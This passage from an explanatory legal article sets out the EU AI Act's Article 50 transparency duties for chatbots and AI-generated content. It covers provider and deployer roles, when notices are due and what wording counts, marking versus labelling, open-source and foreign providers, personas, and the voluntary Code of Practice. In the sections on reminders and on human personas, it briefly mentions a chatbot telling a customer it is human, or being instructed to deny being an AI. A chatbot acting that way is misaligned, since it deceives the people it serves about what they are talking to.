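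This should give providers under the AI Office little reassurance, because the Office has five years to impose a fine, and for a continuing breach that period starts only when the breach ends. A provider that adds a missing notice in December 2026 could therefore be fined until December 2031 for the months without it. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports on draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the period, up to a limit of ten years.

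## Common misstatements about who must disclose, what and how often

Most mistakes about the content of the duty come from applying a rule for one party, or one kind of output, to another. The rules are easy to mix up because Article 50 binds both providers and deployers, covers both conversations and content, and requires visible notices in some cases and invisible marks in others.

### "The business that uses the chatbot must disclose"

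TIC's en la Web's *Tu chatbot de atención al cliente ya incumple la ley* (2026), a Spanish article for web agencies and small firms, says Article 50 is about its readers, the deployers who put a chat widget on a web page. It acknowledges that the duty falls mainly on whoever designs and markets the system, but says a business that deploys a chatbot without a visible notice has its own duties under Article 50.

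Article 50(1) places no such duty on deployers, because it binds only providers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, a web page that summarises the rules, does not list chatbots among the things deployers must tell people about. The Spanish warning is still useful, because many businesses that think of themselves as users are in fact providers.

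If a shop subscribes to a vendor's chatbot that appears on the shop's website under the vendor's brand, the vendor is the provider and the shop owes no notice under Article 50(1). If the shop pays an agency to build a bot and runs it under its own name, the shop is the provider, because it had the system developed and put it into service as its own. The shop is also the provider if it builds its own chat window on a general-purpose model from a company such as OpenAI. The European Commission notes in its guidelines that Article 50 does not explicitly apply to such models, and it only encourages their developers to help with disclosure.

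If the shop modifies a vendor's system and runs it under its own name, the shop becomes the provider of the new system under the guidelines, while the vendor stays responsible for the original. The Commission gives new training data as an example of a modification, but does not say how small a change can be and still count. Uploading the shop's opening hours is very different from retraining, but long instructions that change what the bot does are harder to classify.

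Many shops probably just take a vendor's bot as it is, call it "Laura" and add their logo. The Commission does not address this case. The Act's definition of a provider covers a shop that puts its name on a system only if the shop also developed the system or had it developed. Article 25 makes a company a provider if it puts its name on someone else's system, but only if that system is high-risk. The vendor therefore probably still owes the notice. A shop that hides the vendor's notice is in a weaker position, because it has arguably modified the system and may also be misleading its customers under consumer law. TIC's en la Web sensibly advises businesses to ask their vendors to confirm in writing which duties each side covers.

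### "Every reply must carry a label"

Article 50(5) of the Act, which sets the form and timing for all four duties in Article 50, requires that people be given the information "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure". The European Commission's summary page is less precise. It states that people must be informed "whenever they interact" with an AI system directly, which could be read as requiring disclosure at every interaction.

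According to paragraph 40 of the European Commission's guidelines, one prominent notice before a person's first interaction with the system is likely to be enough in most cases. Under paragraph 143, a notice should appear at least once at the start of each session. The two differ for a customer who returns the next day, because that customer has already had a first interaction but is starting a new session. A greeting or banner that appears whenever the chat opens satisfies both.

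The Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings. These include systems that deal with children or elderly people, AI companions to which users may become attached, and conversations in which users may be in distress. They also include financial, legal and health advice, and complaint handling, which is much of what ordinary helpdesk bots do. The Commission sets no interval for the reminders.

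The Act does not mention reminders. The Commission can argue that Article 50(1) requires people to be informed, and that someone who has been talking to a companion for weeks may have forgotten a notice from the first day. A provider can reply that Article 50(5) requires only a notice by the first interaction. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, goes further than the Commission in *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals* and recommends several notices during the use of any interactive system. But the Commission also warns of "banner blindness", where people stop noticing a message they see all the time, which is a good reason not to label every reply.

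Under paragraph 40, even if the opening notice was good, the system must disclose that it is an AI when a user asks what it is or when the exchange suggests that the user is confused about this. A bot that opens with a clear banner but later tells a customer that it is human does not meet this standard.

Labelling individual replies also makes sense where staff and an AI write in the same chat, because the duty then covers only the AI's replies.

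### "A line in the terms of use is enough"

TIC's en la Web describes a pattern from audits of clients' websites in which the legal notice mentions artificial intelligence in a general paragraph on privacy, but the chat window does not mention it. The Act lets the provider choose how to disclose, but Article 50(5) requires the information to be "clear and distinguishable". A sentence that users see only if they open the terms of use does not meet that requirement, as the European Commission confirms in paragraphs 38 and 142 of its guidelines. The terms can also repeat the disclosure.

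Paragraph 38 also rejects several notices used in chat windows. A generic reference to an "assistant" is too ambiguous. "Services on this website use AI" is too general, because it does not tell users that the AI is the one answering them. "This system uses LLMs" names the technology (large language models) without explaining what it means for the user. AKOS also considers "I am a digital assistant" inadequate. On the phone, a distinctive tone can help people with impaired vision, but the Commission does not accept a tone alone as disclosure.

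The Act does not mention the word "assistant", so the Commission is interpreting the Act when it rejects the word as a disclosure. The interpretation is sound, because a shop assistant is a person and some people work remotely as "virtual assistants". The wording is also easy to fix, since one of the Commission's model notices is "This is an AI-powered assistant".

The Commission recommends placing the notice near the box where the user types. If children may use the system, they must be able to understand the wording. The notice must be accessible if other EU law requires the service to be accessible, as it does for public bodies' websites. Article 50 creates no accessibility rules of its own.

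### "All AI-written text must be labelled"

This is probably the most widespread of these errors. *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026) opens by stating that the rules require "machine-written text to be marked and disclosed". *AI Regulation Brings €15M Fines for Opaque Chatbots* (Chen, 2026) refers to "mandatory labelling of AI-generated content" without mentioning any limits. TIC's en la Web tells small firms to label posts, product pages and automated emails.

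These statements merge three duties.

| | Article 50(1) | Article 50(2) | Article 50(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Provider | Provider | Deployer |
| What it covers | Conversations with an AI system | AI-generated or altered text, images, audio and video | Deepfakes, and some published text on matters of public interest |
| What it requires | A notice that people can perceive | A mark that software can detect | A label that people can perceive |
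| When | By the first interaction | On each output | By the first exposure to each item |

Article 50(2) generally covers text, so the provider of a chatbot that writes its own answers must normally mark them. Readers do not see these marks, and the shop that uses the chatbot does not have to add them. The European Commission excludes source code and very short outputs, such as single words. The Act exempts AI that only helps with standard editing, which in the Commission's view includes correcting grammar.

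The duty to label text visibly under Article 50(4) is much narrower and covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Even then, a deployer needs no label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission expects this review to include fact-checking, so a quick spelling check is not enough. The exception no longer applies if an AI rewrites the substance after the editor has approved it.

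The shop therefore doesn't need to label ordinary product descriptions or a blog post about its new opening hours. The Commission makes an exception for descriptions with claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability, so an unreviewed AI text praising the medical benefits of a tea would probably need a label. An email that an employee drafts with AI, reviews and sends to a customer doesn't need one. If an AI agent conducts the correspondence itself, Article 50(1) applies, and the Commission suggests an AI label at the top of the message.

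One answer on the Commission's Q&A page wrongly attributes the chatbot duty to Article 50(2) instead of Article 50(1). The error was already there on 27 July 2026 and was still there on 26 August. Because the grace period covers Article 50(2), a provider that relied on this answer could have concluded that its older chatbot had until December to display a notice.

### "Open-source and foreign chatbots are exempt"

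Article 2(12) of the Act excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they fall under Article 50. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide to the rules for open-source projects, calls the exception "surprisingly limited".

A developer's duties under Article 50 depend on whether it releases an AI system or only a part of one. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who publishes a model or software library that is not itself an AI system has no duties under the article. A developer who releases a ready-to-use chatbot has duties, as does a company that builds a helpdesk bot from open-source parts and runs it under its own name.

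Anyone can delete the notice from open-source code. The guidelines hold a provider responsible for the system "as placed on the market or put into service by that provider", which suggests that the original developer is not responsible for a version someone else has altered. A business that removes the notice and puts the altered bot into service under its own name becomes a provider itself.

The Act binds foreign providers if they put a chatbot on the EU market or if people use its output in the EU. On its face, the rule on output could cover almost any chatbot on the internet, but the Commission says that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use in the EU should not be enough on its own. A Brazilian shop that delivers only within Brazil should not owe a notice just because someone in Lisbon opens its chat window. It does owe one if it starts selling to Portugal and offers the chatbot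 to customers there.

### "The Act bans human names and personas"

Article 50(1) does not regulate a chatbot's name or behaviour, as long as people know that it is an AI. A shop can keep calling its chatbot "Laura" if the chatbot introduces itself as an AI. *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes Article 50 as requiring transparency rather than restricting AI.

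A human persona makes it harder to justify leaving out the notice, because it makes the AI less obvious. The European Commission also does not accept a human-like representation as a disclosure if it may mislead users. TIC's en la Web ends by asking what an agency should do when a client wants a discreet chatbot that seems like a real person. The agency can give the bot a name, a warm tone and a sense of humour, but it cannot leave out the notice or instruct the bot to deny being an AI.

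A realistic face or voice can also trigger Article 50(4). The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-generated or altered image, audio recording or video that resembles someone or something "existing" and that a person would wrongly take to be genuine or true. The Commission reads "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist, and it expressly mentions realistic AI-generated avatars. On that reading, an AI-generated video of "Laura", who has never lived, can be a deepfake that the shop, as deployer, must label.

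This stretches the Act's wording, since an invented person does not exist. The Commission justifies it by the purpose of preventing deception, but a court could disagree. Permanently labelling the avatar as AI-generated would probably satisfy both paragraphs. A stock photograph of a real person is not a deepfake, because it is not AI-generated.

### "A chatbot that discloses is lawful"

Telling users that they are talking to an AI satisfies only Article 50(1). Recital 137 says that complying with the transparency duties does not in itself make a system or its output lawful. The European Commission gives the example of emotion recognition at work or in schools, which the Act generally bans even if it is disclosed. A chatbot that interviews job applicants can breach the rules for high-risk systems, once they apply, even if it discloses that it is an AI. Data protection law also requires companies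 to give customers other information, such as why they are collecting their data.

Some providers may instead look to the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. The Code covers only Article 50(2) and 50(4), together with Article 50(5) as it applies to those two paragraphs. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*, a law firm's note, is therefore too broad when it reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have found the Code adequate to show compliance with "Article 50 obligations". According to Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, the Code's main requirements are several layers of machine-readable marking from providers, and labels on deepfakes and certain texts from deployers.

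News coverage may have encouraged the mistake. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes transparency on AI content with landmark labelling Code* correctly mentions the chatbot duty, but because it does so in a report on the Code, a reader could easily assume that the Code covers that duty.

Signing the Code has advantages for the duties it covers. Authorities will focus on whether signatories follow it, and may reduce a fine if they do. Providers that do not sign should expect more requests for information. But the Code is voluntary, and Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, even with the paragraphs it covers.

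No equivalent code exists for chatbot notices. The European Commission leaves providers to choose their own measures under Article 50(1), taking the guidelines into account. So a provider that has signed the Code still needs its own evidence that users see the notice, such as dated screenshots of the chat window.
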